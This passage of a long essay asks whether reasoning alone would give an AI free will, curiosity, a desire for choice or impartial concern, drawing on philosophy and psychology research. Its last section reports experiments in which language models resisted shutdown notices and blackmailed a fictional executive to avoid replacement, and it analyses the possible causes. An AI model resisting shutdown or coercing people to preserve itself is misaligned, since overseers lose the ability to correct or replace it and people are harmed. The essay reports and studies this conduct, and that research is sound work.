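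The contrary decider reverses the answers in bold, so it answers no, yes and no. It disagrees with Decider 1 about problem 1, with Decider 2 about problem 2 and with Decider 3 about problem 3, so it can't be any of them. The same reasoning works for an endless table. Alan Turing used it in the 1930s to prove that no general method can tell whether a computer program will ever stop.

Turing's proof allows programs to run forever, but real deciders have deadlines. Lloyd considers deciders limited to T steps and counts a failure to answer by the deadline as a no. Anyone can find out what such a decider will answer by running it until the deadline, but this is no faster than waiting for its decision. If a general method could always predict the answer within T steps, a contrary decider could apply it to itself and give the opposite answer before the deadline, which leads to the same contradiction.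 So any method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider itself.

Lloyd also writes that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much computation, *on average*, as making them, but his proof doesn't establish that. It rules out only a method that is quick and correct in every case, so a method could still be quick and correct about almost everything people actually decide. In Lloyd's own example, he would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order his usual half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order.

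Lloyd ends with a test in which an agent asks itself whether it makes decisions, whether a computer could in principle simulate its reasoning, whether it can at least partly model its own behaviour, and whether it can predict its decisions beforehand. He thinks an agent that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last will probably believe it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself, but he thinks a phone's operating system could pass.

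Lloyd asserts this final step but doesn't prove it. People can't predict their next sneeze or tonight's dream, but they don't regard either as a free choice. An agent that couldn't foresee its decision might conclude only that it hadn't finished calculating. Lloyd's theorem helps explain why decisions can seem open to an agent that never evolved, but it doesn't explain why the agent would believe in free will, let alone resist arguments against it.

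### What people put in the gap

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Minsky had already suggested where the resistance comes from. Minsky argued that a man answers general questions about himself by consulting a simplified mental model of himself. In some parts of the model he sees rules, such as that he gets irritable when he is tired, but in others he sees none. He could attribute the rest of his behaviour to chance, but he finds being controlled by chance as humiliating as being controlled by rules. So he attributes it to a "will" that neither rules nor chance can explain. He can't say anything informative about this will, because whenever he notices a regularity in his behaviour, he moves it to the part of the model that has rules.

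Minsky conjectured that this humiliation goes back to childhood, when people learn to recognise compulsion and dislike it. When they later hear that laws of nature control their behaviour, they react as if the laws were another person ordering them about. He expected intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about free will as people are.

A machine seems more likely to share people's confusion about free will than their stubbornness about it. Minsky saw no logical reason why a machine couldn't have a complete description of itself, but it couldn't analyse every step of its thinking as it went along, so some gap in its view of itself is likely. He attributed the stubbornness to a dislike of compulsion, which a machine might not have. It could then label the gap "unknown" and leave it there, as an engineer does with a part of a system that she hasn't yet examined. A language model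 might pick up the human attitude from human writing, but that would be mimicry rather than a result of its incomplete self-model. Minsky didn't test his conjecture about childhood, though psychologists have since found signs that emotion affects what people believe about free will.

### Wanting to punish

Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014) argued in *Free to punish* that people often blame someone first and then judge that he acted freely, and that they believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. In one experiment, participants who had read about an immoral act expressed more belief in free will than those who had read about a neutral one. In another, students came to believe in free will more strongly after hearing about an apparently real case of cheating in their class. Clark's doctoral dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, also reports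 that people thought morally bad historical figures had had more freedom of choice than good ones.

These experiments measure both the belief that a particular person, such as a thief, acted freely and the belief that people in general have free will. Monroe and Ysidron (2019), in *Not so Motivated After All*, ran two exact replications and one close replication. They did not find that thinking about wrongdoing strengthened people's belief in free will in general, but they confirmed that people attribute more freedom to someone who behaves badly than to someone who does something neutral.

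Monroe and Ysidron explained the second finding without appealing to a wish to punish. When somebody breaks a norm, his situation doesn't explain why he did it, so observers conclude that he chose to. People at a funeral, for example, might think about a man's choice of clothes if he came in a swimsuit, but not if he came in a dark suit. Monroe and Ysidron found that any breach of a norm, whether good, bad or merely strange, led people to attribute more free will to the person.

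Clark, Bo Winegard and Azim Shariff responded in *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021) with 14 new studies of 4,014 people and three meta-analyses. Wrongdoing correlated at 0.25 with the free will that participants attributed to the wrongdoer, across 22 studies, and at 0.13 with belief in free will in general, across 27. With two groups of equal size, these correlations amount to differences of about 0.5 and 0.26 standard deviations. In eight studies, the effect appeared even though participants thought the neutral behaviour broke norms at least as much as the bad behaviour did, so surprise can't be the whole explanation. Surprise may still contribute, because people also attribute extra freedom to those who behave unusually well, whom they have no wish to punish. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) say the correct explanation is still disputed.

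If belief in free will makes people more willing to punish, weakening that belief should make them more lenient. In *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, Oliver Genschow and his colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Arguments against free will did lower people's belief in it, but the researchers found no evidence that this changed anything else. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) had suggested a possible reason, which is that people blame somebody based on whether that person was able to choose, without relying on a general theory about human freedom.

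An agent that never felt resentment could also benefit from knowing whether somebody was able to choose. The threat of punishment may deter a thief but not a sleepwalker, so an agent that wants to prevent theft has a reason to tell them apart. If the seriousness of a theft led it to overestimate the thief's freedom, its predictions would only get worse. If people make this error, it probably comes from the emotions that Strawson called reactive attitudes rather than from good reasoning about deterrence.

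### Across cultures and in childhood

If belief in free will grows out of planning and resentment, it should occur in every culture. The evidence depends heavily on what researchers ask. In *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?* (2010), Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described two universes to students in the United States, India, Hong Kong and Colombia. Earlier events completely cause everything in the first universe, including people's decisions, and everything except those decisions in the second. Most students in each place thought our universe was like the second. Most also thought that nobody in the first could be fully responsible for what they did.

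Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues got a different result in 2019, when they surveyed 5,268 people in 20 countries about particular wrongdoers. Participants tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he couldn't have acted otherwise or wasn't the ultimate source of his action. Whether he was the ultimate source affected how free and blameworthy Americans, Europeans and people in the Middle East judged him to be, but it mattered little to participants in Asia.

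Much of the difference between Sarkissian's and Hannikainen's results may arise because Sarkissian's students considered a universe in the abstract, while Hannikainen's participants had somebody to blame. Clark, Winegard and Baumeister (2019) argue in *Forget the folk* that people don't have a single intuition about whether free will is compatible with determinism, but say the two are compatible when they want to hold someone responsible.

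People in different countries may also be answering different questions. In *The Weirdness of Belief in Free Will* (2021), Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues compared the English phrase "free will" with its usual translations. The Lithuanian phrase expressed much the same concept, but the Chinese, Hindi and Mongolian ones did not. They calculated that 91 per cent of participants in earlier research came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and concluded that belief in free will is not a psychological universal.

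That conclusion is about the concept of free will, and people can feel that they are free to pick up a cup without having a word for that concept. Lam and Yeung, in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and found that ordinary people, especially educated Americans, mostly use the term for the ability to choose according to their goals without coercion. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they also think that a free choice can't be determined by prior causes. If the everyday idea is this modest, it may be more widespread than the philosophical one.

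Research with children supports this possibility. Tamar Kushnir and her colleagues found that American four-year-olds understood that people could choose between simple actions. Between four and six, children became more likely to say that people could act against their own desires, for instance by not eating something they badly wanted. When Nadia Chernyak, Kushnir and others interviewed children aged 4 to 11 in Nepal and the United States, both groups said that people could choose to do what they liked and couldn't choose to do the impossible. The youngest children in both countries thought social obligations limited what a person could choose. American children believed this less as they grew older, which suggests that culture influences what children think people can choose.

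The simplest part of the belief thus appears early in the places where researchers have looked for it, but it isn't necessarily innate. By the age of four, children have reached for one toy instead of another and have been held back by an adult. These experiences could teach them the difference between being able to do something and being prevented from doing it.

### Wanting to choose

An agent could believe it is free and not care how many choices it has. People and some other animals do seem to care. Lauren Leotti, Sheena Iyengar and Kevin Ochsner argued in *Born to Choose* (2010) that the need for control is biologically based and that choosing is how we exercise it. They drew on experiments in which pigeons, rats and monkeys preferred having a choice even when it brought no extra reward. For instance, pigeons tended to prefer having two keys to peck rather than one, although they got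 the same food either way.

The food in the experiment does not easily explain the pigeons' preference, but outside the laboratory such a preference would be useful. A bird with two sources of food still has one if the other runs out, so selection could have favoured a liking for having alternatives, just as it favoured a liking for sweetness. The birds could also have learned from experience that a second option is useful.

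Experiments with money give stronger evidence that people value choosing for its own sake. Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez, Cass Sunstein and Tali Sharot reported in 2017 that people gave up money to make decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and that overconfidence didn't explain it. But people who want to choose don't reliably want more options. In a 2000 experiment, Iyengar and Mark Lepper found that shoppers were much more likely to buy jam after seeing 6 varieties than after seeing 24, though a 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments found that having more options had almost no effect on average.

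The desire also varies with upbringing. In an earlier study, Iyengar and Lepper gave children in San Francisco word puzzles. White American children did best when they picked the puzzles themselves, while Asian American children did best when they believed their mothers had picked them.

A planner with no evolved liking for choice would still value options that might be useful. Suppose one restaurant serves only soup and another serves soup and salad, and tomorrow's meal will be worth 1 to you if you get what you feel like eating and 0 if you don't. If there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want salad rather than soup, the first restaurant is worth 0.7 and the second is worth 1, so the extra option is worth 0.3. If you already know that you will want soup, the salad option adds nothing. A planner that cared only about the meal would never give up more for an option than it adds to the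 meal's expected value, whereas somebody who values choosing itself might.

McCarthy's 2005 paper gives a way to compare freedom without putting a value on it. One situation is at least as free as another if every result achievable by a single action in the second is also achievable by a single action in the first. He noted that more choice is usually better but that people sometimes want less, as when they burn their bridges or promise to love somebody until death. They may fear that their preferences will change, or the commitment may benefit them now. He found the conditions for wanting less choice too difficult to formalise.

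Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a numerical measure in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what it will later observe:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is its action and S′ is what it observes afterwards. I is the mutual information between A and S′, measured in bits, and max means the agent picks its actions to make I as large as possible. In a predictable world, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If only two doors open, it has 1 bit, and if it is locked in, it has 0. It also has 0 if a fault sends it to a random room whatever it does, because its actions no longer affect where it ends up.

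A designer can build a robot that tries to increase its empowerment, and the robot would seek out options without having been selected to do so. But empowerment is a poor guide to what options are worth. A panel of 1,000 buttons that each light a different lamp gives an agent about 10 bits, while two doors give it 1 bit even if one leads to the only hospital. Turner and colleagues' measure of power has less of this problem because it takes into account how well an agent could achieve various goals. An agent with a goal would care about the doors if it needed the hospital, and wouldn't care about the lamps. Reasoning therefore supports wanting useful options, but a desire to choose for the sake of choosing has to come from something else, such as selection, learning or a designer.

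### Minds that want to serve

If the desire for freedom is separate from intelligence, designers might be able to build intelligent AI without it. Philosophers have mainly considered whether this would be ethical. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discuss a cow from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that people bred to want to be eaten and that recommends parts of itself to diners. Schwitzgebel and Garza think it would be wrong to create an AI system with human-like moral standing that valued itself so little. They want designers to give AI systems with that standing self-respect and the freedom to explore their own values, including values that conflict with their makers'.

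Steve Petersen argued that it needn't be wrong to build a robot person who enjoys doing laundry, since human beings didn't choose the desires that evolution and upbringing gave them either. Adam Bales replied in *Against Willing Servitude* (2025) that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy, even if the systems were content.

These philosophers disagree about whether anyone should build a willing servant, but their arguments assume that it is possible. Nothing in the work of McCarthy, Minsky or Lloyd rules it out. A robot butler planning dinner would have to treat its options as open, and it might be unable to predict which dish it would choose, but it could still be glad when its owner chose instead.

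Such a butler would want some freedom for its owner's sake. It would want a car if it might need to fetch medicine, and it would object to being locked in a cupboard when there was work to do. It might also resist an instruction that it thought would harm its owner, as the robot in the off-switch game ignores a person who makes too many mistakes. An observer could easily take this for a love of independence. One test would be to offer the butler an afternoon off, with the chores done and the owner away, and see whether it wanted to do anything with the time.

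## Curiosity and impartial concern: could reasoning supply them?

Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to be curious, even about subjects that don't help with its tasks, because it couldn't act well in a world it didn't understand. A robot butler, for example, might read about volcanoes. Some also expect such an agent to care about everyone, because it would see that its own good matters no more than anybody else's. If they are right, a machine with no evolutionary past could acquire both traits just by reasoning.

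### The value of an unknown lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, expect intelligent agents to find things out without feeling curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they distinguish the function of curiosity from the emotion. The function is finding things out, which almost any agent needs to do. The emotion includes an urge to investigate, pleasure in the answer and, in humans, approval of that pleasure.

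An agent can do the work by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it can expect to do if it finds something out. Suppose it has ten pulls to divide between two levers. One always pays 5. The other pays either 0 every time or 10 every time, with equal odds, and the agent doesn't know which. Ten pulls of the familiar lever bring 50. If the agent tries the unknown lever first, it can stay with it if it pays 10 and switch back if it pays 0:

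If the unknown lever pays 10: 10 × 10 = 100

If the unknown lever pays 0: 0 + 9 × 5 = 45

On average: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 45 = 72.5

The first pull of the unknown lever pays 5 on average, the same as the familiar one, so the whole advantage of 22.5 comes from what the agent learns. More generally, if n pulls remain and p is the probability that the unknown lever pays 10, trying it is worthwhile when p is greater than 1/(n + 1). A one in ten chance is therefore enough with ten pulls left, but the chance has to be better than even when only one pull is left.

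After the last pull, this agent gains nothing by learning what the other lever would have given. Many people would still want to know. In a 2009 experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka, monkeys preferred to find out early whether they were about to get a large or a small drink of water, although knowing didn't change what they got. They seem to have wanted the information for its own sake. Outside a laboratory, early information is often useful, which may be why the desire exists.

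### When an agent can't calculate everything

Some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have estimated beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. A calculating agent with no reason to expect treasure might walk past.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's hunches about what to investigate come from evolution, which kept the ones that tended to be useful. A mind that didn't feel curiosity could study past cases in which information turned out to be useful for unexpected reasons, and adopt a policy for when to investigate. It might always look into a strange squawking in the bathroom, but examine discoloured ground only when that took little effort, and adjust the policy based on the results. They think this could work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People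 were satisfied for centuries with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts, and the mathematics of real lightning often bores students.

Limited computing power is a more serious difficulty. With 20 levers and ten pulls, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion, and outside a textbook, pulling one lever often changes what the others do. No real agent could calculate the value of every piece of information, so it may need a built-in preference for the unfamiliar. Programmers often supply one. A well-known rule called UCB1 gives each lever a score and pulls the lever with the highest:

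score = average payoff so far + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of this lever, ln is the natural logarithm and payoffs range from 0 to 1. Suppose that after 100 pulls, one lever has paid 0.6 on average over 90 pulls and another has paid 0.5 over 10. The first scores 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, so the program next pulls the lever it has tried less, without calculating what it might learn from doing so.

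A limited agent may therefore need a drive in the sense of a rule that favours the unfamiliar, and some simulations of agents that can't plan far ahead support this. But the agent doesn't have to enjoy discovery or want it for its own sake. Rewarding novelty for itself can even hinder exploration. In 2018, Yuri Burda and his colleagues put a learning agent in a maze and rewarded it when it encountered things it couldn't predict. When they added a television that showed random pictures, the agent made much slower progress through the maze.

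Built-in drives matter most at the beginning. An agent can learn that investigating things is often useful only if it has already investigated some or can draw on others' experience. A newborn animal can do neither, which helps explain why animals evolved curiosity. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would know a great deal of human history, so it could start with a policy of investigating. They also allow that if training rewarded an AI system early on for exploring at random, the system might develop investigative instincts, though these probably wouldn't match human curiosity.

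### Boredom and pleasure

Boredom makes people stop repeating themselves and try something new. An agent could achieve the same thing by calculating when to stop exploring and use what it has found. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and can't work out the best recipe in advance. It spends a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once the improvements become negligible, it eats the best one over and over until the end of time, knowing that a human would find this boring but not caring.

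They treat pleasure and pain the same way. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without the prospect of a thrill from winning. Pain, they suggest, probably began as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, and later became a general signal not to repeat an action. When an action goes badly, a planner could just lower its estimate of how well that action works. A machine could learn from such signals whether or not it felt anything.

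An unfeeling agent need not become curious just because it would enjoy being curious. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can foresee that if it changed itself to pursue happiness, it would be glad of the change. But it would also spend resources on being happy and make fewer cubes, so it refuses. They compare the offer to a drug that makes people delight in opening car doors. Hardly anybody would want the drug, even though opening car doors is useful.

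The same reasoning limits their claim that an AI system with a basic drive of curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. It would if it valued discovery only for its usefulness. If discovery were one of its final goals, it would refuse, as the cube-maker refuses happiness, because replacing the drive would lead to less discovery. Reasoning can therefore give an agent with unfinished plans a reason to investigate, but the wish to know things for their own sake has to come from selection, learning or a designer.

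### The case that only reason explains impartial concern

Finding things out usually helps the agent that does it, but caring about strangers as much as oneself usually doesn't help an agent leave more descendants. Kin selection doesn't favour helping strangers, and many of them will never be able to reciprocate.

The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer made this the basis of an argument for reason in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They drew on the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". Sidgwick called the resulting duty universal benevolence. It is the core of utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much well-being as possible overall. Davies (2015), in an unpublished critique, sets out the argument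 along these lines:

1. A creature that gave no extra weight to its own survival or its relatives' would tend to leave fewer descendants.
2. Selection therefore can't explain the belief in universal benevolence by its usefulness.
3. Selection did favour a general ability to reason, because reasoning is useful.
4. That ability also leads people to conclusions that were no use to their ancestors, such as Fermat's last theorem in mathematics.
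5. By reflecting carefully, people can see that everyone's good is equally important and that a rational being should aim at the good in general.
6. Universal benevolence follows from these two principles, so reason explains why people believe in it.

Sidgwick was troubled because pursuing only one's own good seemed to him as rational as being impartially concerned for everyone's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution settles the matter. Natural selection explains why self-interest seems so reasonable to people, which gives them grounds to distrust that impression, but it doesn't explain the appeal of impartiality.

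This is a debunking argument, which casts doubt on a belief by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Crisp (2025), in a paper with the same title as theirs, objects that selection favours creatures that care most about themselves and their kin, rather than pure egoists. By this test, egoism, the principle that people should pursue only their own good, is as safe from debunking as universal benevolence. But Crisp now finds egoism less secure on other grounds, partly because he doubts that there is a lasting self whose good could have priority.

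### Street's Darwinian dilemma

De Lazari-Radek and Singer were responding to the philosopher Sharon Street, who had used evolution against a much wider range of beliefs. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued against value realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anybody's attitudes. She began from the claim that selection has greatly influenced what people value, including their survival, their children and those who help them. Realists must then say whether selection led people towards the independent truths:

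- If it didn't, most human values are probably mistaken. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
- If it did, realists have to explain why seeing the truth about value helped ancestors reproduce. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation, which is that valuing one's children makes people look after them whether or not any such truth exists.

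Street concluded that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. She also thinks reasoning can't correct selection's errors from a neutral position, because people always judge some of their values by other values they hold. If humans had evolved like social insects, they might have cared about their own survival only as far as it helped the community, and they would have started reasoning from that value.

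De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that selection was more likely to produce a general ability to reason than one that stopped working whenever a conclusion was bad for reproduction. This is plausible for mathematics, where a proof of Fermat's last theorem rests on axioms that don't require the mathematician to want anything. It is less convincing for ethics, because an agent has to care about something before a principle of equal concern will affect what it does.

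Davies raises the related problem that everyone's good could be equally important because nobody's good matters from the point of view of the universe. The titanium cube-maker could accept that one person's good matters no more than another's and give both a weight of zero. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that an agent that ignores the good isn't fully rational. That may be true in their sense of "rational", but such an agent could still plan, predict and invent as well as one that cared.

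In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) argues that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's debunking argument undermines their own view. Universal benevolence requires equal concern for everyone's good but doesn't specify what that good is. Utilitarians usually say that suffering is bad, but selection explains that belief at least as well as it explains favouritism towards one's family, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits favouritism, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to care equally about everyone's good without knowing what it consists of.

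Even if selection can't explain a belief, the belief may be false, and something other than reason may have produced it. People might have learned it from their culture, or it might be a by-product of feelings that selection favoured for other purposes.

### Extending sympathy to strangers

Darwin proposed a mixed explanation in *The Descent of Man* (1871). People began with sympathy for members of their own tribe. As tribes joined into larger communities, a little reasoning led people to extend that sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met, and then to other nations and to animals. Peter Singer took up the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981).

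On this account, selection only had to favour concern that responds to cues such as a child's crying, and strangers' children give the same cues. Norms of fairness could then extend this concern to everyone. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*, a forum post about AI, argues that social animals tend to evolve such norms because members of a group react with hostility to unfair treatment. Once people accept a rule against favouring some members of the group without a reason, others can ask why they leave out foreigners.

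Crisp's criticism of another part of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's case supports this explanation. They cite thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence that careful people independently arrive at universal benevolence. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base duties on social roles and reciprocity, and are far from the impersonal utilitarian principle. We would expect this if people had extended local sympathies and norms by different amounts.

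### People who give a kidney to a stranger

A few people make large sacrifices out of concern for strangers. In *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014), the psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues compared 19 people who had each given a kidney to a stranger with 20 similar people who hadn't. They measured the size of the participants' brain structures, and recorded their brain activity as they looked at emotional facial expressions.

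The donors' right amygdala was larger on average, even after the researchers adjusted for total brain size. According to the review *Psychopathy to Altruism*, the donors also responded more strongly to frightened faces and less strongly to angry ones. Earlier research had found roughly the opposite in psychopaths, who have a smaller amygdala and respond weakly to other people's fear.

These results point towards emotion more than reasoning, as does most later work. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* compared 25 donors with 27 other people. In the anterior insula, a region involved in feeling pain, responses to one's own pain and to another person's were more alike in the donors than in the comparison group.

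*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) tested the moral opinions of 61 donors and 58 controls directly. The donors were more concerned than the controls about harm, but not about any other category of moral concern in the questionnaire. They were also more inclined to agree that people should help others impartially, but no more willing to accept harming some people in order to help a greater number. A strict utilitarian would accept both, so the donors don't seem to have become impartial by adopting utilitarianism as a whole.

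Marsh's team scanned only nineteen donors, and did so after they had donated, so the scans can't establish that a sensitive amygdala led them to do it. Differences between donors and other people also don't explain where the general human capacity for sympathy comes from. A strong reaction to a frightened face depends on seeing the face, so it isn't impartial, whereas many donors agree to the operation without having met the recipient.

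Something has to connect the feeling to a person the donor can't see. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* notes that people who make such sacrifices give reasons ranging from religious faith to explicit utilitarian arguments. A donor who already cares about suffering might reason that a stranger's kidney failure is as bad as a friend's and that a small risk to herself could give somebody years of life. Somebody who didn't care about suffering could follow the same argument without being moved to donate. Reasoning can widen concern and make it more consistent, but the donor must already care about somebody's well-being.

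### Which values to give an AI system

If reasoning alone produced impartial concern, developers could leave a sufficiently intelligent AI system to reach it on its own. If it doesn't, they have to give the system some concern for others and decide which human values to start from. *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* proposes that a well-designed AI system would take its goals from the evolved creatures that made it and care about itself only as a means of helping them.

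Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain why debunking arguments complicate such proposals. Some of these arguments are local, meaning they challenge particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species. If a local argument succeeds, developers might leave that value out. But an argument against favouring humans would also leave them unsure how much human interests should count compared with those of AI systems, and a machine with perfectly impartial concern might not put people first.

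Other arguments, such as Street's, are global, meaning that they challenge all values of a certain kind. If human values were entirely unreliable, developers couldn't avoid the problem by telling a system to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement. Dale and Saad don't claim that the global arguments succeed, and they favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. In a moral parliament, as philosophers usually describe it, rival moral views have influence in proportion to their credibility, so a debunking argument could reduce a view's influence without eliminating it.

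Dale and Saad also warn that an AI system might change its own values after encountering a debunking argument, even an unsound one. Suppose developers give a system concern for people, and it later concludes that this concern is only a leftover of primate evolution. By the reasoning in the cube example, the system would keep the concern if it valued people's good for its own sake, but it might drop the concern if it had cared about them only because it believed some independent truth required it to.

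## Where self-preserving behaviour in language models comes from

Claims about whether an AI system would keep or drop a concern for people still rest mostly on argument. Self-preservation is easier to study because several language models have resisted shutdown or replacement in tests.

A language model that resists being shut down may be imitating the people and fictional machines in its training text. It may be trying to finish a task first, or it may have had conflicting instructions and misjudged which mattered more. Training may also have given it a lasting goal, such as completing tasks or staying in operation.

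In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Mimicry should come mainly from pretraining and a lasting goal mainly from post-training, so researchers can learn something about where self-preserving behaviour comes from by changing one stage and leaving the other alone.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

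In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported the best-known case of shutdown resistance. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would run a script to switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

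Telling the models to comply with a shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its work, it still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

The shutdown would have stopped the models from finishing work the researchers had assigned, so a model could have resisted without caring about its own existence. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tried to separate the two motives in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's: they counted a run as compliant only if Gemini immediately asked for the next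 problem and so triggered the shutdown.

| Instructions and situation | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe Gemini so that a newer model can replace it | 100% |
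| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

Gemini behaved like the delivery robot at the top of the stairs, which has no reason to protect itself once its delivery is cancelled. If Gemini had been trying to survive, it should have complied less when told it was about to be wiped, and it should have resisted a shutdown that came after the maths. It did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, 500 for each version, when they had the clearer instructions or had already finished the task. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

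Gemini may also have resisted in some runs because it took the shutdown notice to be part of the puzzle it was solving. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply under the original set-up, it raised this possibility in its written reasoning. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but it raised the possibility in 89 per cent of them.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda blame ambiguous instructions for the resistance. Ambiguity explains why a model had to choose between the maths and the shutdown, but not why it so often chose the maths. Explaining that requires something like a tendency to finish tasks. The advance warning wasn't very ambiguous either. One reader compared the situation to a quiz-taker being told to let go of the pen if anyone comes for it, and hiding the pen instead.

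A critic in the discussion of Google DeepMind's post argued that the models probably recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful but give more weight to explicit instructions. Another participant replied that the results required only narrow instrumental reasoning about this task and this shutdown, and were no evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The critic answered that a general tendency would just be the same reasoning applied to more tasks. They disagree more about what future models will do than about this experiment. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed it came from a wish to survive.

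Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single kind of task and no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that continued despite a clear instruction came from one model out of 13. Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 resisted at similar rates at first but responded very differently to the same instruction, so resistance seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains a model to rank instructions.

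### Blackmail at a fictional company

The blackmail test that Boudry criticised comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They gave 16 models the role of an email agent that could avoid being replaced by threatening to reveal an executive's affair. In the main version, the instructions also gave the agent a goal that the company's new direction threatened. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

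In passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm. It attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, and said it knew of no such case outside experiments.

Ambiguous instructions explain these results less well than they explain the shutdown study. When Anthropic added explicit warnings against harmful behaviour, the models blackmailed less often but didn't stop. Some also resorted to blackmail when they were threatened with replacement but had no conflict over goals. This result looks most like a wish to survive, though an email agent might also resist replacement because it couldn't finish its ordinary work once replaced.

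The models' written reasoning often follows the argument that almost any goal gives a reason to stay in existence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example in which the model's goal was to serve American interests. The model wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to do so, and concluded that it had to prevent this. Omohundro's chess robot would reason in the same way, but a model imitating a computer in a thriller would also write the same sentences.

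Anthropic had a partial answer to Boudry's objection that the model was only continuing a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. So it wasn't simply playing along with something it had labelled as fiction. But characters in thrillers also think their situation is real, so a model playing such a character might well write that the situation was real.

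A later result supports Boudry. Kutasov and colleagues varied the name of the AI character in a related test, in which the model had an opportunity to sabotage research. Claude Sonnet 4 often misbehaved when its character was named Claude, but it behaved considerably worse when the character had another name. A system acting to protect itself or its goal would have no reason to behave differently when the name changed. The difference makes sense if the model was predicting how its character would behave, because post-training had taught it much more about Claude's behaviour than about that of other AI characters.

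### A simulated world without a task

If a model protects itself only to finish its work, it should stop when it has no work. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents running on eight models in a simulated 30-by-30 grid and gave them no goal. The agents used energy at every step and died when they ran out. They could collect energy, share it, use it to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

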